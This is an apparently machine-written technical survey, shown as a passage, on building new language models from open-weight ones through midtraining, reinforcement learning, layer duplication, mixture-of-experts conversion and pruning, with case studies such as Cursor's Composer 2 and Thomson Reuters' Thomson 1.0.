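# Building new language models on existing open-weight models: methods, capability gains and provenance

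## What building on an open-weight model involves

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets through training and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, including the Chinese companies Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek, publish the weights for download, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model. The download normally includes the code to run the model, but not the training data.

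A second developer can take those weights, alter the network's structure, train it further and release the result under a new name. The older model is called the starting model and the new one a derived model. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with Kimi K2.5. The choice of base later caused a dispute over disclosure. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built its Thomson 1.0 models on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, present the method as a blueprint for other institutions.

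### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. At each position in the text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred.

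In midtraining, the developer keeps that objective but selects a smaller body of text that is rich in whatever the model should get better at, such as mathematics, code or very long documents.

Post-training changes the objective too. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt (a rollout), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

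A base model has been through pretraining, and sometimes midtraining, but not post-training. It continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the 2026 technical report on a reasoning model of that name, says that the base model has broad knowledge, but its training has not yet specified how it should behave, carry out long tasks or budget its computation. Post-training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests and often reasons at length and uses tools. Many developers use "base" more loosely, for whichever checkpoint they started from.

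The amount of data each stage uses varies considerably. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects the figures that developers have disclosed, some of which appear below beside Microsoft's.

| Model | General pretraining (tokens) | Later next-token phases (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 120 billion, to lengthen the inputs it can handle |
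| OLMo 2 (7B version) | about 5 trillion | three runs of 50 billion, with the resulting weights averaged |
| Apple Foundation Model | 6.3 trillion | 1 trillion of better data, then 100 billion of long documents |
| Qwen3 | 30 trillion | 5 trillion of better data, then hundreds of billions of long documents |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion | 3.55 trillion |

The later phases thus range from under 1 per cent of the pretraining total to more than a sixth of it.

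The computing power needed to train on a given number of tokens depends on how many parameters process each token, which in most large open-weight models is a small fraction of the total. These models use a mixture of experts: some or all of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters, but its router picks 8 of 512 experts, so only about 35 billion parameters are active at a time. Qwen3.5-397B, the larger of Thomson's two starting models, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion. Memory requirements still depend on the total, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so even a short training run on such a model needs a sizeable cluster.

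A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. This gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for Microsoft's pretraining and about 7 × 10²³ for its midtraining.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for this way because the model writes its own training text. The legal AI company Harvey trained its model Tenet on only about 1,750 tasks, but a single rollout could run to more than 1,000 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the work used roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. A derived model's second developer may also account for most of the compute behind it. Build Fast with AI, a tutorial site, describes a chart for Composer 2.5, the successor of Composer 2, that attributes 85 per cent of the compute to Cursor's own training and 15 per cent to the underlying Kimi models, though this figure is second-hand and should be used with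 care.

### What "midtraining" means

The term "midtraining" is recent and has no widely accepted precise definition. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The paper defines midtraining as a stage that needs more compute and data than post-training but less than pretraining, and that markedly changes the quality and mix of the data to achieve a particular aim, such as adding a new domain or language, handling longer inputs, or preparing the model for reinforcement learning. The stage may also include changes to the architecture that make the model more efficient to run.

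Mo and colleagues define it as a series of phases before supervised fine-tuning in which the data gets better, the inputs get longer and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines.

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, define midtraining more strictly. They first show how widely developers' use of the term varies. The developers of phi-3.5 meant adding languages and long documents, those of Yi-Lightning meant a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data, and those of OLMo 2 meant a declining learning rate combined with new data mixtures. Tu and colleagues reserve the term for training that carries over the learning-rate dynamics of pretraining and deliberately keeps a share of the pretraining data, so that earlier abilities survive. They use "continued pretraining" for further training on domain text without regard for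 these conditions, in which the model may lose some of its general capabilities.

The difference matters for derived models because someone who downloads a set of weights rarely gets the original data or the optimiser state (the running statistics used to adjust each weight). On a strict reading of Tu and colleagues, hardly anyone except the original developer could midtrain a model. In practice, researchers use the term more broadly. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more at a declining one, and called this midtraining. Chen and colleagues use the same word for Thomson, while Rush calls the equivalent step in Composer 2 continued pretraining.

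Here, "midtraining" means further next-token training on a smaller, selected body of data, no matter who carries it out. Wang and colleagues use the term in the same broad sense but also include changes to the architecture. The "mid" is only roughly accurate. Thomson's starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the midtraining came after Alibaba's post-training and before Thomson Reuters' own.

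### Between fine-tuning and pretraining from scratch

Most organisations that adapt a model do far less than this. They write better prompts, connect an unchanged model to a search tool, or fine-tune lightly. A popular method of light fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the developer trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and runs the model with W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 7,000 and the rank r is 64, the developer trains 896,000 numbers instead of 49 million, or less than 2 per cent as many.

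At the other extreme is pretraining from scratch, and MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful example because Microsoft AI was so particular about what went into it. The company processed its whole pretraining corpus in-house, from public and licensed sources. It used no open training datasets and no text generated by language models, and tried to remove AI-written material from what it had collected. It also ruled out distillation from other companies' models, that is, training on their outputs. Reinforcement learning began from a model that had never seen examples of written-out reasoning. The pretraining ran on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and before settling the design Microsoft AI tested its choices on a ladder of models, the smallest with 365 million active parameters, because a change that helps at small scale often helps less at large scale. A developer who starts from published weights skips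 all of that testing and also gives up the choices that it informed. (Microsoft did borrow one component, an existing OpenAI tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, because it fitted the company's other tools.)

These decisions followed the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". Microsoft AI argues that a model acquires skills faster by imitating another model, but that those skills lack the steerability and robustness needed for a long course of reinforcement learning. The argument is about distillation, but it is also relevant to derived models, because their developers take over the original weights and anything the first developer distilled into them.

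Thomson lies between these two ends. Chen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of training a LoRA correction, and put the model through both midtraining and post-training. The technical team never had more than three dozen people or 368 Nvidia B200 chips. They went from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to the finished models in three months. The final training run of the larger model cost less than $450,000 in chip time, but development as a whole cost about $40 million. One drawback, by their own account, was that they had no control over the data that had gone into the open-weight model.

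### Who builds this way, and why

Thomson Reuters wanted what Chen and colleagues call sovereign AI, an organisation's ability to build, run and govern its AI independently. A company that owns the weights can decide when a model changes, what values it reflects and where confidential data goes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a company still depends on chip makers.

Cursor wanted a coding agent that could compete with the strongest models but cost much less to run. According to Rush, the company added midtraining on code because a lower next-token loss reliably led to a better agent after reinforcement learning.

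Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3. Its stated goals for the research were to build frontier legal AI on open-weight models and to create systems with which law firms can build specialised models that they own. It also reports that Tenet is cost-efficient, because open-weight models are cheaper per token and the training favoured attempts that used fewer tokens for the same quality. Harvey trained Tenet by reinforcement learning with a rank-64 LoRA over the entire network, which puts it near the light end of the scale in the number of weights changed. The training still took two months on 150 chips, since every rollout has to pass through the full model.

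The evidence is thinner for Cognition, an American company that makes software-engineering agents. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), a survey for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Cognition and the British startup Cosine each made their main products by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to Kimi models. Wu attributes the trend to lower running costs at high volume, freedom to deploy the model anywhere and less reliance on other companies' interfaces. Prime Intellect, an American company that develops tools for open AI training, built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air, another Chinese open-weight model.

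Developers also build on open-weight models to make them work better in a particular language. The benchmark paper *NitiBench+* (2026) covers several models adapted for Thai, including a family built from Qwen3-8B-Base through further pretraining on Thai text. The results were not always good. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which was built on an Nvidia Nemotron model, made no searches in a test where its starting model had averaged 2.9.

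A model can draw on open-weight models without being derived from one. Thinking Machines Lab did not start its Inkling model from anyone else's weights, but Wu reports that Inkling's architecture largely follows DeepSeek-V3 and that its first round of supervised fine-tuning used synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5.

### Cursor's move to its own pretraining

Cursor soon began to pretrain as well. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, whose AI division runs the Colossus data centre, saying it had been "bottlenecked by compute". Composer 2.5, released in May, was still built on Kimi K2.5, but in *Introducing Composer 2.5* Cursor said that it and SpaceX's AI division were training a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. At a conference in June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a general model, not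 just one for programming, and spoke of 1.5 trillion parameters and more than 100,000 chips, according to Zhidongxi's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026).

The from-scratch model was probably the one released in July as Grok 4.5. In *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, Bao linked it to a joint release due that week. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data and a deliberately broader data mix than Composer 2.5's. The words "from scratch" do not appear there, so the identification rests on the timing, the partners and the general scope.

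The new supply of chips made it possible for Cursor to pretrain, but only partly explains why it wanted to. The most direct statement of its motives is from a talk by Lee Robinson of Cursor, available only second-hand in ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026). According to this summary, Cursor wanted a larger and smarter model, full control over pretraining instead of relying on an open base, and the chance to add data that would make the model useful beyond coding. The summary contains errors (it dates Composer 2.5 to 2024 and gives Qwen, not Kimi, as its example of an open base), but its account of why Cursor wanted broader data agrees with Cursor's own description of Grok 4.5.

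SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and by December the product had become Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). When Grok 4.5 launched in July, Cursor kept offering the smaller Composer 2.5 and promised more models of that size, but it did not say whose weights they would start from.

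## Choosing the starting model

A developer can rerun a training stage that went wrong, but changing the starting model means beginning again. Chen and colleagues concede that the architecture in particular is hard to change in later stages. The list of candidates also changes quickly. Forkast reports that between 27 July and 25 August 2026, four Chinese developers each released a large open-weight model: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

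A developer can narrow the list with a series of checks, starting with those that take the least work. The first are whether the licence permits the intended use and whether the developer can afford to train and run a model of this size. The next are how well the model already answers questions about the subject and whether the base model, an instruction-tuned version or both can be downloaded. The last are how much the model improves under reinforcement learning and whether it has the abilities that newer models acquire in pretraining, such as handling long inputs.

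Size alone rules out many candidates. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion, with 18 billion active. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill 2.8 terabytes of memory before any training starts. Kimi K3 also needs nearly six times as much computation per token as GLM-5.3-Flash, both in rollouts and in serving customer requests.

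### How Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on three tests of its own.

FreshBench tests coding knowledge. Cursor created the questions from moments when an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web to finish a task, and a web-searching agent checked the answers. In the state-tracking test, the model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits. A coding agent has to keep track of such edits as it works. Cursor scored the test by the average character-level distance from the correct file, because a right-or-wrong score depended too much on single-character slips.

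The last test measures perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Cursor ran this test on its private codebase, which could not have been in the candidates' training data. It published the total loss (the negative log-likelihood) instead of the perplexity. This is a fairer comparison because the models' tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which distorts a per-token average.

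| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi K2.5 came first only on coding knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 came first on the other two tests, with a total loss about 15 per cent lower than Kimi's. Cursor says it chose Kimi for its generally strong results and for other reasons, such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure, but gives no speed figures. The differences in state tracking were probably too small to matter much. Closed models ranged from 27 (Gemini 3 Flash) to 177 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) on that test, and GPT-5.4, which had the best FreshBench score, scored only 103.

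Cursor ignored benchmarks of coding agents when choosing a starting model, because reinforcement learning can change a model's agentic skills so much that early scores predict little. GLM-5 would have looked stronger on those benchmarks. It scored 42.7 on CursorBench, Cursor's internal set of real programming tasks, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5.

Some evidence suggests that the loss is a better guide. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of midtraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and the versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Because these were all versions of one model, the experiment does not establish that loss can rank models from different companies, and Cursor did not pick the candidate with the lowest loss. Still, the tests are easy to copy, since they need only some private text and a record of where earlier models got stuck.

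### A base model or an instruction-tuned one

A base model has fewer fixed behaviors, so its new developer can choose the answer format, tone, refusals and reasoning style without first undoing another company's decisions. However, the developer must then do all of the post-training, and some base models are too weak to go straight into reinforcement learning. *Distributional Clarity* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B because the base version did not follow instructions well enough.

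Chen and colleagues started Thomson from instruction-tuned models to keep the skills that Alibaba had trained into them. This is unusual for a project that includes midtraining, and they found that midtraining damaged those skills disproportionately. They first tried gentler training, with lower learning rates, fewer tokens or a LoRA correction. Each option protected general abilities but reduced the model's knowledge of the new domain by a similar amount. After post-training, none of these versions beat a model that had skipped midtraining. They succeeded by midtraining aggressively and then averaging the new weights with the old ones.

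Further training can erase skills or strengthen them, even in models with closely related starting points. *NitiBench+* includes two models built from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano family. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped searching and almost stopped citing the right laws. Its citation F1, which combines the precision and completeness of its citations, fell from 0.194 to 0.005. SEA-LION v4.8's average number of searches rose from 2.9 to 4.7, and its citation F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.335. The two projects trained their models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as the type of starting model.

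An instruction-tuned model is usually the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to add knowledge to a capable agent, as long as the developer tests for lost skills after every stage. A base model makes more sense for a developer who wants close control over behaviour and can afford full post-training. Chen and colleagues found that changes to the midtraining data had similar effects on both kinds of model once they had merged the weights, so a developer can also run cheap experiments on one kind and apply the results to the other.

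They also point out that later generations can start from the developer's own earlier models, which they think makes the original dependence on an open-weight model matter less and less. This seems right for skills and knowledge, but it is less clear for unwanted behaviour inherited from the first model, which may survive several rounds of training.

### Withheld base models and Arcee's "true base"

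Developers can start from a base model only if its maker has published it. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in sizes from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters but, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, only some of them came with base models. When a model has no published base, developers can sometimes use an older one. Lucas Atkins, chief technology officer of the American company Arcee AI, told Interconnects that GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 came from further post-training of the GLM-4.5 base. Developers can therefore start from that base, but they lose what the later post-training added.

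Even published base models have often been trained on a good deal of instruction data. For example, Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues report in *Domyn-Small* that the Italian company Domyn used examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning for a quarter of its second pretraining stage. Such a model already behaves in some ways like an assistant, though its maker calls it a base model.

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes three versions of a model with about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Preview is lightly post-trained and ready for chat. Base is the model after all 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. TrueBase is a checkpoint from the same run at 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee lowered the learning rate and without any instruction data. Arcee released it for developers who want to start from such a model.

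The earlier stopping point has two main effects. First, the training data is more general. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases of pretraining with a token ratio of 13:4:3, each richer in code, mathematics and science than the last. On those figures, the first phase lasted about 11 trillion tokens, so TrueBase comes from within it. Second, the learning rate is still high, which makes further training easier. With two smaller models, Arcee had lowered the rate to zero and had to raise it again before training them to handle longer inputs.

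VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* suggests that regulated companies could use TrueBase for audits and for their own alignment training, which is plausible. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full training mix, partly by rewriting web pages as questions and answers. TrueBase was very probably trained on some of this text, so "true base" does not mean that the model learned only from human writing. A developer who starts from TrueBase must also make up for the 7 trillion tokens of training and the long-input training that it lacks.

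### Why models respond differently to reinforcement learning

Two models can solve many of the same problems and still gain very different amounts from reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model that Wang and colleagues had midtrained to respond better to reinforcement learning. They gave both models the same reinforcement learning, then sampled 256 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Qwen solved 91 per cent of the problems that OctoThinker solved at least once, and was right more often on most of these shared problems.

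Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call distributional clarity, meaning how cleanly a model's probabilities separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They give each answer a score P, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. For each answer i, they then calculate a, the average distance between its score and the scores of other answers in the same group (correct or incorrect), and b, the average distance to the scores in the opposite group:

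s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

The silhouette coefficient, S, is the average of s over all answers to a problem and runs from −1 to 1. If two correct answers score 0.90 and 0.88 and two incorrect ones score 0.72 and 0.70, the groups are compact and far apart, and S is about 0.89. If the correct answers instead score 0.90 and 0.70 and the incorrect ones 0.88 and 0.72, the groups overlap and S is about −0.44.

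If a model already gives its correct answers higher scores, reinforcement learning strengthens that tendency. Compact groups also make the updates less noisy, according to a mathematical analysis by Sun and colleagues. In their tests, Qwen answered correctly 52.3 per cent of the time on problems where S was positive and 6.5 per cent where it was negative. The figures for OctoThinker were 40.8 and 3.1 per cent.

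They then tested the idea by multiplying the training updates for each problem by exp(−0.2 S), so that problems with low clarity counted for more. They treated S as negative whenever the model scored its incorrect answers higher on average than its correct ones. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After standard training | After reweighted training |
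|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0 | 42.1 | 43.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 14.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.3 | 22.3 |

Llama scored higher than OctoThinker before training but much lower afterward, so a model's initial benchmark score can be a poor guide to the result. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Sun and colleagues trained Llama on easier problems to suit its weaker reasoning.

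The reweighting results suggest that clarity has some effect. On OctoThinker, the silhouette method gave 30.1 per cent, while random weights gave 27.5 and weights that favoured problems with a low success rate gave 28.7. But these gains are small compared with the differences between the models, so clarity may not be the main cause of those differences. Most of the other evidence is correlational. S and accuracy rose together during training, which could simply mean that a better model has more of both. Qwen started with a higher S than the other two models, but three models are too few to show that S can rank candidates in advance. A short trial of reinforcement learning on each finalist is a more direct test, and the developer can calculate S from the same rollouts.

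### Old starting models and models made for adaptation

An older starting model may limit the result, as with Domyn-Small. Domyn built it on its own Italia 10B, which it had pretrained in 2024 on about 9 trillion tokens and had not designed for reasoning. The company added 503 billion tokens of further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on 3.85 million examples, and three rounds of preference training and reinforcement learning. Even so, Domyn-Small scored 35.7 per cent on AIME 2025, against 90.0 for Qwen3.5-9B and 70.4 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. Angarano and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in reasoning to the age of the starting model, which predates the practice of optimising pretraining for reasoning. They also mention that reinforcement learning had not fully converged.

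The starting model's age is unlikely to explain the whole gap in scores. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which also descends from a 2024 model, scored 51.2 per cent in the same comparison. Domyn had also trained its model to be brief, capping answers at 8,192 tokens and penalising length in the first round of reinforcement learning. The finished model averaged 5,190 tokens per AIME problem, while Qwen3.5-9B averaged 18,668. Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from shorter reasoning.

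The evidence on long inputs is clearer. Italia 10B could handle 16,384 tokens. Domyn doubled this through training, then extended it to 131,072 without further training by rescaling how the model encodes positions. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, Domyn-Small's score fell from 59.5 at 32,000 tokens to 29.6 at 64,000, while Qwen3.5-9B's fell only from 89.8 to 87.9. But OLMo-3-7B-Think, a much newer model than Italia 10B, scored 17.2 at 64,000. A developer should therefore test models for the ability it needs instead of relying on their release dates.

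Some models are designed for adaptation from the start. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from a university in Abu Dhabi, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The institute pretrained it on about 12 trillion tokens, then used midtraining to teach it to handle long inputs and to show it examples of planning, deduction and backtracking. Many developers leave such examples until fine-tuning. The institute found the model competitive with larger reasoning models after a simple round of supervised fine-tuning, which also added tool use.

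The institute also released the full training data and its mixing proportions, so other developers can include some of the original data in later training to limit forgetting. Thomson Reuters could not do this with Qwen, so it used general-purpose data from an outside supplier, DatologyAI. The drawback of K2-V2 is that it is more expensive to run. It is not a mixture of experts, so all 70 billion parameters are active, compared with 32 billion in Kimi K2.5.

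## Changing the model's structure

A developer may find a capable model too expensive to run, as could happen with K2-V2, or may want a larger model than any available. In either case, the developer can change an existing model's structure by copying most of its weights into a new network, adding new weights where needed, and training the result until the parts work together. This training is a form of midtraining and often uses the original model as a teacher.

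Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately. Leaving out some details, a layer turns its input x into x′ as follows:

h = x + Attention(x)

x′ = h + FeedForward(h)

Each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so a network often still works, though less well, after a developer repeats or removes a block.

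### Adding layers

Depth up-scaling makes a model larger by repeating some of its layers. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) started with two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B and joined layers 1 to 24 of the first copy to layers 9 to 32 of the second. The resulting 48-layer model contains the original layers 9 to 24 twice, and no layer starts from random weights.

Layer 9 was trained on the output of layer 8, but after the join it receives the output of layer 24. Joining two complete copies would make this mismatch worse, because layer 32, whose output is almost ready for predicting a token, would feed into layer 1, which was trained on unprocessed input. Measured by the difference in layer numbers, the mismatch is 31 for two complete copies and 15 after the cuts. Kim, Park and colleagues think the smaller mismatch explains why their model recovered so quickly.

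Before further training, the enlarged model performed worse than Mistral 7B. Afterwards it averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B. More than half of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The extra training data could have produced much of this gain without the extra layers. Training the original model on the same data would make the comparison fairer, and *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes such a baseline in its experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

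The software company ServiceNow has used the method several times. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes how the company enlarged a Mistral model from 12 to 15 billion parameters by duplicating middle layers. Repairing the enlarged model took 100 billion tokens of training, half of them from an open corpus that stood in for Mistral's unpublished training data. Between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, the GSM8K score rose from 75 to 85 per cent and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68 to 72. The enlarged model beat the original on 11 of 12 benchmarks, and ServiceNow estimates that it needed less than 20 per cent of the compute required to train from scratch. The company also tried making the feed-forward blocks wider, but training was very unstable at the start. It made smaller versions by dropping layers, but these led to weaker reasoning models.

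*Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* (2025) applies the same method to Pixtral-12B, a model that can also read images, and expands its text network from 40 layers to 48. After more midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a far larger model, had the same score. It is unclear how much the eight added layers contributed, because the score also reflects the later training.

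Choosing which layers to duplicate more carefully can avoid most of the initial damage. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) compares the vectors entering and leaving each layer and duplicates a run of layers that change them little. Even before further training, the enlarged model scored about as well as the original. The added layers were therefore of little use until training made the copies function differently from the originals.

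The added layers also increase the computation needed for every future token. A model with 48 layers needs about 50 per cent more per token than one with 32 similar layers. In *MIDUS*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the extra computation by replacing the duplicated feed-forward blocks with lighter memory lookups.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. *Sparse Upcycling* (2022) converts such a model into a mixture of experts by copying each feed-forward block several times and adding a router to choose among the copies. This adds parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token.

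*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a simple example of converting a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. The developer splits a feed-forward block in half and copies each half, making four experts. The router picks two experts for each token, and its starting weights ensure that it always picks one copy of each half. Together, these two experts compute what the original block did, so the new model starts with the same output as the dense one.

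But *SPRI* (2026) explains that experts that start as identical copies tend to stay similar, while random changes can damage what the model knows, especially when the developer can't do much further training. Its method derives the differences between experts from a mathematical decomposition of the original weights. *MASKerade* (2026) keeps the original feed-forward weights frozen, and each expert is a learned mask that switches off some of the connections.

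In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) converted the small dense model Qwen3-0.6B into mixture-of-experts models. For one version, they cut each 3,072-unit feed-forward block into eight slices of 384 units and copied each slice to make 29 experts, for a total of 232 per block. They then replaced a random part of the expert weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The router picks eight experts per token, so the active width is still 3,072 units. The model has 8 billion parameters, but only 0.6 billion are active, as in the original.

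Marco-MoE's developers trained the converted model on 5.1 trillion tokens, which is closer to a second pretraining than to a repair. In a trial with a larger version, the converted model learned much faster than one trained from scratch, but the trial lasted only 100 billion tokens, and the advantage may not have lasted through the full run. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that training from scratch becomes more efficient beyond a certain number of tokens, and that conversion helps less when the dense model is larger or has already had more training. Those experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and a few hundred billion tokens, so they don't establish whether the advantage lasted for Marco-MoE.

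*Sparse Upcycling* found that converting a dense model into a mixture of experts was most useful when the additional compute was between 10 and 60 per cent of that used to train the original. With about 50 per cent additional compute, two converted T5 language models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Jiang and colleagues report that their finished models outperform others with 3 to 14 times as many active parameters, although some of this advantage comes from new multilingual data and from distillation. Most large open-weight models are already mixtures of experts, so the method is now mainly of interest for small ones.

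### Removing and replacing blocks

Pruning makes a model smaller and faster by removing parts of it. Nvidia's Puzzle method uses a search to choose which parts to remove, and *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes its use on two of Meta's Llama models. For every layer, Nvidia built several alternatives, including one without attention and others with the feed-forward block cut to between 87 and 10 per cent of its width. It trained each alternative separately to imitate the block it might replace, then measured its quality, memory use and speed. A solver chose one version of each layer to maximise total quality within set limits on memory and speed. Finally, Nvidia trained the assembled network to match the original model's predictions.

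The smaller of the two models, with 49 billion parameters, was made from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and needed training on 40 billion tokens to repair it. On a single H100 chip, it had five times the throughput of the original. The advantage fell to about 2.2 times when the original ran in its best configuration, split across four chips.

In the larger model, removing attention left several feed-forward blocks in a row. Nvidia merged these into fewer, wider blocks that could run in parallel.

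Nvidia has since extended Puzzle to mixture-of-experts models. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon et al., 2026) applies the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich et al., 2026) applies it to Nvidia's own Nemotron-3-Super.

| Derived model | Parameters, before and after | Training tokens for repair | Score, before and after | Speed gain |
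|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 405 billion to 253 billion | 153 billion | 88.6 to 88.1 (MMLU) | 1.71× (latency) |
| gpt-oss-puzzle-88B | about 120 billion to 88 billion | 84 billion, then reinforcement learning | 58.2 to 58.7 (average of eight tests) | 1.22× on short texts, 1.63× on long ones |
| Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B | 120.7 billion to 75.3 billion | 120 billion during pruning, more on long inputs, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 to 70.7 (benchmark average) | about 2× |

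Some losses don't show in the averages. For gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, Nvidia removed a quarter of the experts and limited 8 of the 18 full-attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, the score at high reasoning effort fell from 46.8 to 40.8, even though Nvidia had used that test to decide which attention layers to limit. On the RULER retrieval test, the score rose from 45.8 to 56.0. Nvidia had also adjusted how the model encodes positions, a change that might have helped the original model too.

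The pruned model also produces longer outputs. At medium reasoning effort, they were 57 per cent longer than the original's, enough to cancel nearly all of the 1.63× speed gain, although the pruned model's average score at that setting was higher. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues therefore recommend measuring completed requests instead of tokens per second. By that measure, the gain was at most 1.29×.

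Pruning in stages seems to work slightly better than pruning all at once, because removing part of one layer can change the importance of the others, and a single search doesn't account for this. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues pruned in three rounds, with repair training on 24, 43.2 and 52.8 billion tokens, and recalculated the importance scores each time. This raised the benchmark average by 0.57 points over a single round. The score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, still fell from 59.5 to 56.9, and the final reinforcement learning helped little. Pruning also saved enough memory for a single H100 to handle eight requests of a million tokens at once, where the original model could handle only one.

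This kind of repair does not require the original training data. For gpt-oss, Nvidia collected prompts, had the original model answer them, and trained the pruned model on those answers.

### Replacing attention with cheaper layers

Attention is expensive on long inputs because the model must compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To do so, it keeps a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token in a cache, which grows with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces this cache with a matrix S of fixed size:

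S_t = F_t S_{t−1} + k_tᵀ v_t

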